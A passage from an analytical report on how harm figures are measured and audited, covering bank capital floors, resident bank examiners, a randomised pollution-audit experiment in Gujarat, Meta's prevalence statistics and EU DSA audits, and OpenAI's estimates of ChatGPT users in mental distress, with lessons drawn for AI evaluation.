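| 2029 | 70% | 98.0 | 98.0 | 7.84 |
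| 2030 onwards | 72.5% | 101.5 | 101.5 | 8.12 |

A bank like this one would have faced no cost in 2025 and almost none in 2026. Most of the cost is still to come, and European banks are lobbying to reduce it.

Banks already have some temporary relief. For example, until the end of 2032, a bank may give certain companies without a credit rating a weight of 65% in the floor calculation if it estimates their probability of default at no more than 0.5%. This relief could be extended to the end of 2036. The condition relies on the bank's own estimate, although the floor is supposed to limit the effect of such estimates.

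In 2026 the European Commission consulted on whether to make the relief permanent, apply the floor to banking groups as a whole rather than to each subsidiary, or change its 72.5% level. The European Banking Federation, an industry body, wants a softer floor. Arnal and Lannoo oppose that and argue that much of the industry's complaint is about losing a margin some banks had come to treat as structural.

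France's supervisor wants permanent changes to the EU's output floor, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*). The Commission has promised not to "lower the bar" but wants to apply the standards in a way that suits Europe (The Brussels Times, *EU finance ministers eye banking overhaul as €11.2b costs expose inefficiencies*). The choice was still open in early November 2026. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) found that permanent relief would give banks the biggest cut by 2033.

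Elsewhere, nearly all of the Basel Committee's members have adopted the floor, according to Eurofi (2026), a European forum on financial regulation. Britain will start on 1 January 2027 and reach the full percentage in 2030, according to the accounting firm KPMG.

In March 2026, the United States proposed a different solution, which would stop the largest banks from using internal models for most purposes other than trading risk. An output floor would then have little effect. Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reports that the proposal also has no output floor for the trading models that would remain.

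### Examiners who work inside the bank

Even with a floor on the total, somebody has to examine the models and the records behind them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US federal regulator, keeps a "continuous, on-site presence" at the largest banks it supervises, according to its *Bank Supervision and Examination*. These examiners are public employees, so the bank cannot hire a more lenient one. In an older handbook, the OCC said it assigned full-time examiners to the largest institutions because their operations were vast and sometimes global.

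The usual objection is regulatory capture, meaning here that examiners who spend years among a bank's staff come to see things as the bank does. In 2013 the OCC asked supervisors from Australia, Canada and other countries to review its work. They recommended taking the resident examiners out of the largest banks, American Banker reported. Their published review (OCC, 2013) also recommended that specialists spend shorter periods at several banks, to make comparisons easier and relieve staff shortages.

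Compliance Week reported that the OCC had about 620 examiners in its large-bank programme and planned to reduce the number on site and move its top experts to industry-wide reviews. Joseph Otting, who later headed the agency, abandoned the plan to move examiners out of the banks. According to Zacks' *OCC Stops Removal of In-House Examiners*, he cited the cost of separate offices and the burden of travelling back and forth. He said that rotating examiners between banks guarded against capture.

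Resident examiners and comparisons across banks are good at finding different problems. A resident examiner can trace an estimate back to the loan files and find out who overruled the model, but may have no way of knowing that 20 other banks rate the same borrower as twice as risky. The bank whose ratio fell from 10% to 7.8% in the Basel Committee's exercise could have followed its own approved procedures perfectly. The same limit applies to AI, where Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators with bank examiners.

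### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, after state inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits, the High Court of Gujarat introduced audits by private firms. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited in three seasons of the year, measured emissions and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed a false report could lose the right to work.

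Audits were priced so low that some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants said that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 rupees.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the Board. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to audits by private firms. By random assignment, 233 of the plants moved to a new system in 2009 and 2010, and 240 stayed with the old one. The new system had four parts:

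- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, arriving unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

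Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent technicians' readings from the same plants.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the backchecks found 59% of readings above it. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

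The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The reduction was 19 points after the researchers adjusted for the roughly three in ten plants that filed no audit in a given year. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they had been assigned and paid centrally. Because the same firms worked under both systems, better auditors do not explain the improvement. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and had been choosing not to report it.

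About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, almost entirely because water pollution was lower. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. The researchers had evidence that those readings were genuine and preferred the larger figure.

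The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, and many of them stayed above the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the Board applied penalties. The Board closed or disconnected plants, or threatened to, in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely to follow. If a commitment had been measured only by the number of compliant plants, it would have shown almost no progress.

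### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot show how much random assignment, the flat fee and the backchecks each contributed, because all three started together and the flat fee was also a pay rise. The 473 plants were too few to test each change separately.

The bonus for accuracy started a year later, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at that point, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus helped, but no randomly chosen group went without it, so the result depends on assumptions about how reports would otherwise have changed.

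Backchecks may also have improved reporting on their own. Auditors under the old system reported more accurately after the colleges had visited one of their clients, presumably because they realised that someone might check them too.

The researchers think each part of the reform depended on the others. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses one, the plant can choose a friendly auditor. If the auditor is assigned but nobody repeats the measurements, the plant can bribe the auditor. A government that copied only one part of the reform would have little reason to expect an 80% fall in false reports.

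The experiment also did not settle who should pay in the long run. The central pool came from money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test a levy on polluters. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, but they call these estimates far from definitive. They also warn that over a longer period the backcheckers might collude with the auditors.

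### What carries over to AI

Under the White House plan of September 2026, each developer will hire its own external auditor, much as Gujarat's factories did, which creates the same conflict of interest. A developer that can replace its auditor after a bad report has the same advantage the factories had. AI auditors won't necessarily invent their findings, however. Reputation may restrain a well-known firm more than it restrained a small pollution auditor, although Duflo and colleagues doubt that reputation is enough without oversight. Company-funded audits can also be critical, as when the mortgage servicers paid for their Monitor's work and still received unwelcome findings.

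Random assignment is harder to copy in AI, which has a handful of leading developers and few evaluators who can examine their systems, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of certified audit firms. An evaluator may also need months to learn how a company works. For settings like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. An independent body could choose evaluators and rotate them every few years rather than assigning them at random.

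Backchecks can work for AI evaluations only where a second team can measure the same thing. In Gujarat, the colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, at the same outlets. A second evaluator could likewise rerun a test on a stored copy of a model or reread a sample of agent logs. If the two teams disagree about whether an agent deleted a file, they can usually settle it by checking the log.

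Many harms from AI have no agreed way to be measured. If two reviewers disagree about whether a chatbot deepened a user's depression, a third opinion will not settle the question as a second water sample might settle one about pollution. Paying evaluators for accuracy is therefore risky, because "accuracy" would mean agreement with the second reviewer, and an evaluator who reported something new would lose money.

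Gujarat also had legal pollution limits and a regulator that enforced them. About 10% of the plants had their electricity or another utility cut off as a penalty at least once in the year before the study. A voluntary AI commitment usually carries no comparable penalty, so more truthful audits might inform the public without changing what the developer does.

The Basel Committee's exercise would be easier to repeat with AI developers. An independent body could give several developers the same 100 incident descriptions and ask each to rate their severity. It could measure how much the ratings differ without knowing which are correct. The developers might well agree on which incidents are worse, as the banks did, but disagree about how much worse, and a weighted total depends on those amounts.

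A floor could then limit the damage from lenient weights. For the invented developer in the first section, weighted harm fell from 1,600 to 1,350 on the stricter scale and from 1,120 to 660 on the gentler one. Suppose the stricter scale is the common standard and no company may report less than 72.5% of its total on that scale. If the developer used the gentler weights, it would have to report 1,160 and 979. Its reported reduction would shrink from 41% to 16%, the same as on the common scale, because the floor applies in both years.

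Such a floor requires a common scale. Banks can check their estimates against later defaults, though these are few, but developers cannot check a severity weight against any later event. Someone other than the developers would have to set the scale, preferably before they build their targets around their own weights. Europe's banks had used their own models for years before the floor was introduced, and they still oppose it.

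## Social media platforms: harm figures under voluntary reporting and under EU law

Social media companies began publishing figures on harm without the legal limits that Gujarat's factories and Europe's banks report against, and they designed the figures themselves. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, issued its first Community Standards Enforcement Report in May 2018 and now publishes one every quarter. The reports cover how the company enforces its own rules on bullying, hate speech, nudity and other matters. The European Union has since made some reporting compulsory and added a yearly audit.

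### Removals, proactive rate and prevalence

The number of removals, which Meta calls "content actioned", also includes posts that the company covered with a warning and accounts that it disabled. The proactive rate is the share of that content the company found before any user reported it. Prevalence, as Meta uses the term, is the share of views that showed content breaking its rules. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) gives these figures for bullying and harassment in the last quarter of 2021:

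| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Content actioned | 8.2 million | 6.6 million |
| Proactive rate | 58.8% | 82.1% |
| Prevalence | 0.11–0.12% of views | 0.05–0.06% of views |

A rise in removals can mean better enforcement or more abuse. Suppose users post 1 million items that break the rules and the platform removes 600,000, leaving 400,000 up. The next year they post 2 million and it removes 1 million. Removals have risen by two thirds, but the number left up has more than doubled. The figure also depends on how each platform counts. When Facebook removes a post with four photos, it counts five pieces of content, while Instagram counts one. Neither counts content that the company blocks before it appears, so better blocking can make the figure fall.

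The proactive rate has a worse problem, because it leaves out everything the company missed. Meta reported in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that its proactive rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, and acknowledged that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". If a platform removes 100 of 2,000 hateful posts, 97 that it found itself and three that users reported, its proactive rate is 97% even though it removed only 5% of the hateful posts.

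Facebook's researchers estimated that the company acted on about 3% to 5% of hate speech, according to documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen described in Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*. Facebook disputed such claims and pointed to the prevalence of hate speech instead.

Prevalence is the best of these measures because it includes harmful content that the company failed to catch. But, like harm per task, it can fall while total harm rises. If harmful views go from 10 million out of 10 billion to 16 million out of 20 billion, prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.08%. A company can also lower prevalence by narrowing its rules, since content it now permits no longer counts. Meta's figures reflect a policy change in the quarter when Meta makes it, so a drop may partly reflect a new definition of harmful content.

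### How Meta estimates prevalence

Meta cannot review every view, so it takes a sample. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compares this to air quality stations, which test a small amount of air to estimate pollution. Meta samples views rather than posts, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one.

Human reviewers then label each sampled item as breaking the rules or not. For some types of violation, Meta samples more heavily where it expects to find them and adjusts for this afterwards. Suppose 90% of views are in the main feed, where 0.02% break the rules, and 10% are in groups, where 0.30% do:

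prevalence = 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 0.30% = 0.048%

Averaging the two rates without the adjustment would give 0.16%, more than three times too high.

Sampling of this kind saves a lot of work, because a simple random sample would need about 845,000 labelled views to produce a 95% range as narrow as 0.05% to 0.06%. Meta has also released software that uses a model's scores to guide the sampling, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). For very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta often finds too few examples to estimate a rate and publishes only an upper limit.

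The 95% range covers sampling error but not labelling mistakes, much as the 99% confidence level in Citi's mortgage tests did not cover wrong records. When violations are rare, even a low rate of labelling mistakes matters. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless view in 10,000 as a violation, they add 0.01 percentage points to the measured rate, a fifth of a true rate of 0.05%. Meta said in its 2022 report that at least two people review every sample and a third settles disagreements, but on its website it says only that two people "may" review a sample.

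The measurement covers the parts of the two services that account for more than 90% of views. It leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct.

### What EY checked

In August 2020 Meta promised an outside assessment of these figures in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* (Sarang, 2020). According to later updates to that announcement, Meta chose the accounting firm EY in May 2021 and published the result a year later. EY examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and Meta's internal controls over producing them. It concluded that Meta had calculated the figures, in all material respects, according to Meta's own stated criteria.

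EY aimed for reasonable assurance, a higher level than limited assurance, but the claim it examined was narrow. EY gave no opinion on whether Meta's rules were suitable or whether reviewers had labelled content correctly. It also warned that another acceptable measurement method could produce materially different figures.

EY could have reached the same conclusion even if Meta's reviewers had missed half of the bullying in the sample, as long as Meta had added up their labels correctly. BDO went further in the mortgage settlement by checking individual loans and recalculating the credit. In an equivalent check at Meta, outside reviewers would have relabeled a sample of posts.

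*Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* (Sarang), Meta's own summary, accurately reported EY's conclusion that the calculations were "fairly stated" and the controls effective. A reader could still easily take it to mean that EY had confirmed how much bullying there was on Instagram.

### The survey that Arturo Béjar made public

Arturo Béjar ran Facebook's user protection work until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. In October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives about an internal survey that indicated much more harm than the public figures did. He described its results to the US Senate two years later.

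*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Béjar, 2023) reports that, in the first results for Instagram users aged 13 to 15, 24.4% had received unwanted advances in the previous seven days. The researchers later revised this figure to 13%. In the same first results, 21.8% said they were the target of bullying and 39.4% said they felt worse about themselves after comparing themselves with others.

| Figure | Unit | What counts | Period | Result |
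|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram bullying prevalence | Views | Content that breaks Meta's rules | October to December 2021 | 0.05–0.06% |
| Target of bullying, ages 13–15 | People | The user says it happened | Seven days in mid-2021 | 21.8% at first |
| Unwanted sexual advances, ages 13–15 | People | The user says it happened | Seven days in mid-2021 | 13% after revision |

The survey was careful, but its figures also needed checking. In its report on the survey, which a court filing made public, Meta (2024) describes asking a random sample of users about five issues each, drawn from a list of 22. The court version has lower figures than Béjar's first ones for the other harms too. Among those aged 13 to 15, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls reported being bullied in the past week, which suggests that the researchers had revised the 21.8% as well. Only about two thirds of respondents reached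 the question about their age. Even the lower figures are far above 0.05%.

Béjar also told executives that 51% of users had a bad experience on Instagram each week, that 1% of those people reported it, and that 2% of the reports led to a removal. On those numbers, reporting led to a removal for about one in 5,000 people with a bad experience. But the 51% is a poor measure of abuse, because the list of 22 issues included seeing too many ads and having the app crash, which no removal could have fixed. It also doesn't cover every issue on the list, because each person answered questions about only five.

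### Why the figures are so far apart

Much of the gap comes from counting people instead of views. Suppose that someone sees 2,000 posts a week and 0.05% of views break the rules. If those posts reach users at random, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^2000 ≈ 63%

With a prevalence of one harmful view in 2,000, most users could be seeing something harmful every week, or all the harmful views could be going to a tenth of users. A regulator would probably want to respond differently to these two situations, but the prevalence figure is the same in both.

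Harm figures also depend on how harm is defined. Someone's holiday photos can make a user feel worse about themselves without breaking any rule. Béjar testified that well over 90% of the problems users reported before 2015 did not violate company policy, and that in half of the most intense cases the content looked harmless to an outsider. A message that seems innocent to a reviewer can be cruel to the person who knows what it refers to. A post may also break a rule without upsetting anyone who sees it.

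Meta's prevalence sample excludes private messages, where 68.6% of unwanted sexual advances on Instagram happened, according to the users who reported them. Most of those advances would therefore have continued even if Meta had removed every violating post from the public parts of Instagram.

The length of the measurement period also changes the result. In the invented example, the chance of seeing a harmful post is 13% over one day, 63% over a week and 98% over four weeks, all at the same prevalence. Béjar's weekly figure of 13% would still be 13% over four weeks if the same teenagers received advances every week, but 43% if each week were independent of the last, so multiplying it by four wouldn't give a reliable monthly figure.

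The states that sued Meta relied on a similar comparison for hate speech. Their complaint cited an internal survey from May 2020 in which 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination, according to Business Insider. Meta's public figure was 10 or 11 views of hate speech in every 10,000 views, Social Media Today noted. The survey doesn't prove that figure wrong, because a heavy user could easily see hate speech every week at that rate. The stronger objection is that someone who read only the public figure would think such encounters were rare.

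### Meta's reply

Meta calls prevalence its most important metric and the most objective way to evaluate its progress. It argues that views reflect the effect on users better than a count of posts does, because a post may reach nobody or a million people. Meta has denied the states' allegations that it hid the risks to children. After a New Mexico jury found against it in March 2026, the company said that it would appeal and that it is "clear about the challenges of identifying and removing bad actors", according to AP's *As New Mexico jury finds Meta platforms harm children* (2026).

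One advantage of prevalence over a survey is that reviewers apply the same rulebook to every sampled item, whereas survey answers depend on memory, wording and who responds. Prevalence is also useful for tracking a policy over time. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022* (Bickert, 2022) reported that bullying prevalence had fallen to 0.08–0.09% on Facebook and 0.04–0.05% on Instagram by that quarter. Those are worthwhile improvements if the definition and the labelling stayed the same.

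But Meta had both kinds of figure, and it could use the survey to test whether safety changes worked, which it could not do with prevalence. Instagram surveyed ordinary users and a comparison group that had not received some of the recent changes. Ordinary users reported seeing fewer disturbing images and having less trouble posting, but they worried more about their data. The researchers found no significant improvement on the other issues they compared. This comparison is much better evidence of whether safety features work than a count of the features launched.

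Béjar wanted regulators to require surveys like this one every quarter, with published results. He also proposed a target of 90% of teenagers saying that they know what to do when something bad happens and that doing it helps. A company that fell short would pay a penalty under his proposal. A company could still influence the results through the wording or timing of the questions, so someone outside the company would need to control both.

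### What US courts have added

The March 2026 verdict came with a $375 million penalty, partly for false or misleading statements. In September another New Mexico jury found 26 wilful falsehoods on subjects including privacy and hate speech, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. That trial was largely about how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data, and it led to a $25 billion penalty (PBS News, *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever*, 2026). These cases concerned what Meta had told the public, and a company can mislead people even with a figure it calculated correctly.

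A settlement in August 2026 requires more checking. Meta agreed with 52 attorneys general to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its services for teenagers, without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Meta must hire an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources" and the right to speak to the attorneys general, and it may not make misleading statements about its safety features (WYSO, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). The auditor will assess whether Meta has introduced the new features and whether they work (The Korea Times, *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The settlement still needed court approval when the parties announced it.

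The test of whether features work matters because teenagers may ignore them. An internal document from another trial showed that only 1.1% of teenage users had turned on Meta's existing daily time limit, according to The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement*. The settlement makes a two-hour limit the default.

### Reports under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms; a separate law, the AI Act, covers AI models. The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must publish transparency reports twice a year that give the number of items they acted on, their reasons for acting, the complaints they received and the estimated error rate of their automated systems.

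At first each company chose its own categories, so readers could not compare reports across companies. The European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, adopted common templates in November 2024. Companies had to start collecting data in the new format in July 2025 and publish their first full reports using it in early 2026.

The templates standardise categories and reporting periods, but each company still decides whether a post belongs in a category. The law also does not require platforms to estimate prevalence. Most of the figures it does require are counts of platforms' own actions, so they have the same weakness as Meta's removal figures. According to KPMG, many platforms still had problems with transparency reporting, among other things, in the second round of audits.

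### The yearly audit

Each of these companies must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess its compliance with the DSA (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). The company chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat's auditors had routinely reported false compliance under the same arrangement.

For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion may be positive, positive with comments or negative. The auditor adds recommendations unless the conclusion is positive without comments. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on a platform negative.

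| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms with published audits | 19 | 21 |
| Negative overall | 18 | 19 |
| Individual opinions: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In the second round of audits, only Stripchat, a pornography site, had a fully positive opinion. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and Temu and XNXX had not yet published their audits. These overall results come from Compact, a professional journal, and the percentages come from KPMG (2026), which audits some of these platforms.

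A journalist could truthfully write either that 19 of 21 platforms failed their audits or that 94% of the auditors' conclusions on individual obligations were favourable. The figures differ because a platform fails overall if it fails any one obligation. A platform with 30 obligations and a 6% chance of failing each would have an 84% chance of failing at least one. The rule gives every failure equal weight, so a minor reporting error and a serious failure to protect children can produce the same overall opinion.

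The positive conclusions also vary in how much they establish. Articles 34 and 35, the DSA's most ambitious provisions, require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or elections. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors had mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process. Several auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had one. The law has no settled benchmarks, so platforms largely defined the standard for judging their own work.

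Besides reading documents, an auditor could sample content and analyse its legality, which *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) considers as part of these audits. That would test the labelling that EY left out of its 2022 work for Meta.

A Commission official was more positive about the first round, telling MLex that the auditors had worked "diligently", that the round was largely a success and that many companies were already correcting problems themselves.

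### Where auditors withhold a conclusion

The Commission uses its own findings to decide whether a platform broke the law, whatever the auditor concludes, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The audits and the Commission's investigations still affect each other. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised auditors that in many cases they should not give a conclusion on an obligation the Commission was already investigating. Its stated reason was that the Commission might hold evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. In the first round of audits, auditors gave no opinion on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The public therefore got no independent opinion on some of the duties that the Commission most strongly suspected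 platforms of breaching.

The practice also leaves few opportunities for an auditor and the Commission to disagree openly. The closest case was the first audit of the social network X, by FTI Consulting. FTI ignored the industry advice and gave negative conclusions on X's risk assessments while the Commission was investigating them. It found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation system, moderation and advertising affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but did not produce it.

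X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, partly because the Commission might interpret the law differently. For the second audit it hired BDO, which followed the industry advice and withheld conclusions on the obligations under investigation. X was entitled to change auditors, and some EU audit rules require rotation, but it replaced a critical auditor with one that could be expected to say less.

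In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. Its investigation of X's systemic risk duties was still open, so the decision did not settle whether FTI had been right.

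## OpenAI's figures on users in mental distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental distress in a given week. It chose the categories and did the measuring itself, as Meta does for prevalence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also claims that the company's latest update to GPT-5, then the model behind ChatGPT, had cut undesired answers by 65% to 80%.

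| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI's post gives only percentages. The head count is based on the 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently claimed. Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics set that total beside the percentages.

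The 0.07% share and the count of 560,000 people are the same estimate, although the first sounds negligible and the second sounds like an emergency. The share is more useful for comparing months, because growth in ChatGPT's user base does not by itself raise it. The count is more useful for planning, such as working out how many people might need a crisis line. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the share were still 0.15%, at least 1.35 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning or intent, 150,000 more than in October.

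Some users show more than one kind of distress, so adding the three counts would count those users more than once. The total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, and just under 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

OpenAI's user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while its message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Dividing one by the other therefore doesn't show how many such messages a person at risk sends. If OpenAI rounded to two decimal places, "0.01% of messages" could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, a threefold range.

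### False positives when a condition is rare

OpenAI uses automated detection to find conversations with users in mental distress, and it acknowledged in a footnote that a system sensitive enough to be useful will also flag some harmless ones. It compared this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose that 700 of every million users, or 0.07%, really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detection system finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

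| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Really show signs | 700 | 560 |
| Do not | 999,300 | 999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,559 |

Only 36% of the flagged users show signs. The system is right about 99.9% of the users who show no signs, but it still flags 0.156% of all users, more than twice the true share.

A company that knows its error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

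Here that gives (0.156% − 0.1%) / (80% − 0.1%), or 0.07%, as it should. But the answer depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the company believed that rate was 0.05%, it would estimate the true share at 0.13%, or about 1.1 million people among 800 million users. If it believed the rate was 0.15%, it would estimate less than 0.01%, or about 60,000 people.

Real systems can be much less accurate than the invented one. Epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a study that used a language model to find mental health conversations in a public collection of chats. On 370 conversations that people had labelled, the model flagged 87% of the true cases and correctly left 95% of the rest unflagged. About two thirds of its flags were right, because roughly one in ten conversations in that sample was a true case. If 0.07% of conversations were true cases and the error rates stayed the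 same, only about 1% of its flags would be right.

Reviewers can remove many false positives by reading every flagged conversation. To find the cases the system missed, they also have to read a large sample of unflagged ones. OpenAI may have done both. Its safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. But the company published no sample size, precision or recall with its estimates, so outsiders cannot tell whether 0.07% is too high or too low.

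Even a perfect detector would find only the distress that shows in what people type. It would miss someone in a psychotic episode who only asks ChatGPT for a recipe. A "possible sign" in a message also doesn't establish that the user has a diagnosable condition.

### How much the answers improved

OpenAI calls an answer undesired if it does not fully follow OpenAI's own written guides, which describe good and bad responses to people in distress. The company measured the improvement in three ways.

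| | Psychosis, mania and related | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in undesired answers, real conversations | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Compliant answers on automated test, before and after | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Fall in failures implied by that test | 89% | 61% | 94% |

The last row is calculated from the one above it. For mental health, failures on the test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%.

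The clinicians found a much smaller improvement than the other two methods did, even though they compared the new model with an older baseline. They used GPT-4o, while the other methods used its successor, the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI said at launch that GPT-5 gave fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies, so the clinicians should have found a larger gain. One likely reason they didn't is that OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to track its performance. A high automated score therefore partly shows that the training worked as intended, and a clinician may still dislike the result. The clinicians also judged only difficult conversations, so their figures don't refute the 65% figure for real use.

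The automated tests also make the older model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which gives the scores to three decimal places, says the company built the tests around cases where its existing models did not yet answer well. That is sensible for engineers, who learn little from a test that every model passes. But suppose two models each fail 5% of conversations, independently of each other. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first scores 0% and the second 95%, though neither is better. Some of the jump from 27% to 92% could be due to this selection, and OpenAI warned that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

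The two October documents also give different figures for self-harm. The post puts the August model at 77%, while the addendum puts it at 87.4% on one test and 80.5% on another. The post presumably used a different set of conversations. Failures fell by 61% on the post's figures, but by only 47% and 44% on the addendum's.

Clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. That is less agreement than it seems, because two people rating at random will often agree. If each rates 80% of answers desirable, they will agree by chance 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If each rates half desirable, they will agree by chance 50% of the time. OpenAI did not publish the share of answers clinicians rated desirable, so readers can't tell how much of the agreement reflects shared clinical judgement. The disagreement does suggest that a fair number of difficult conversations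 have no single right answer to score against.

### Why better answers are not yet less harm

None of these measures shows what happened to the users. A suicidal person can be no safer after an answer that complies with every guideline, or can decide to call a friend because of one that falls slightly short.

The figures also give every undesired answer the same weight, whether it omitted a crisis line or encouraged someone to hurt themselves. As with the invented developer's incidents in the first section, the total could fall sharply without any fall in the most dangerous cases. The prevalence figures don't show severity either. The 0.15% of users could be mostly people with passing thoughts and no means to act on them, or mostly people in immediate danger.

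ChatGPT quite likely gave many fewer bad answers after the update, even allowing for growth in the number of users. If the number of difficult conversations grew by an eighth, in line with the rise from 800 million to 900 million users, a 65% lower rate of undesired answers would still mean about 61% fewer of them.

Some harm may come from a user's relationship with the chatbot rather than from any one reply. Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, described a 35-year-old man who killed himself after the company shut down a ChatGPT persona he called his "beloved". A count of non-compliant answers might have missed his case, whatever caused his death. Safety changes can also distress people. After GPT-5 launched, some users complained that the safer model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend, according to the reporting quoted by Slashdot.

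To measure harm, OpenAI would need to track how users fare as well as how its models reply. It already tests new models on some users before a full release, so it could ask volunteers among users with and without the new model how they are doing some weeks later, much as Instagram surveyed ordinary users and a comparison group. Deaths and hospital admissions would probably be too rare to compare this way, and asking distressed people to take part raises privacy problems. But self-reported distress or contact with a doctor would be more informative than a compliance score.

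### Adler's request for regular reports

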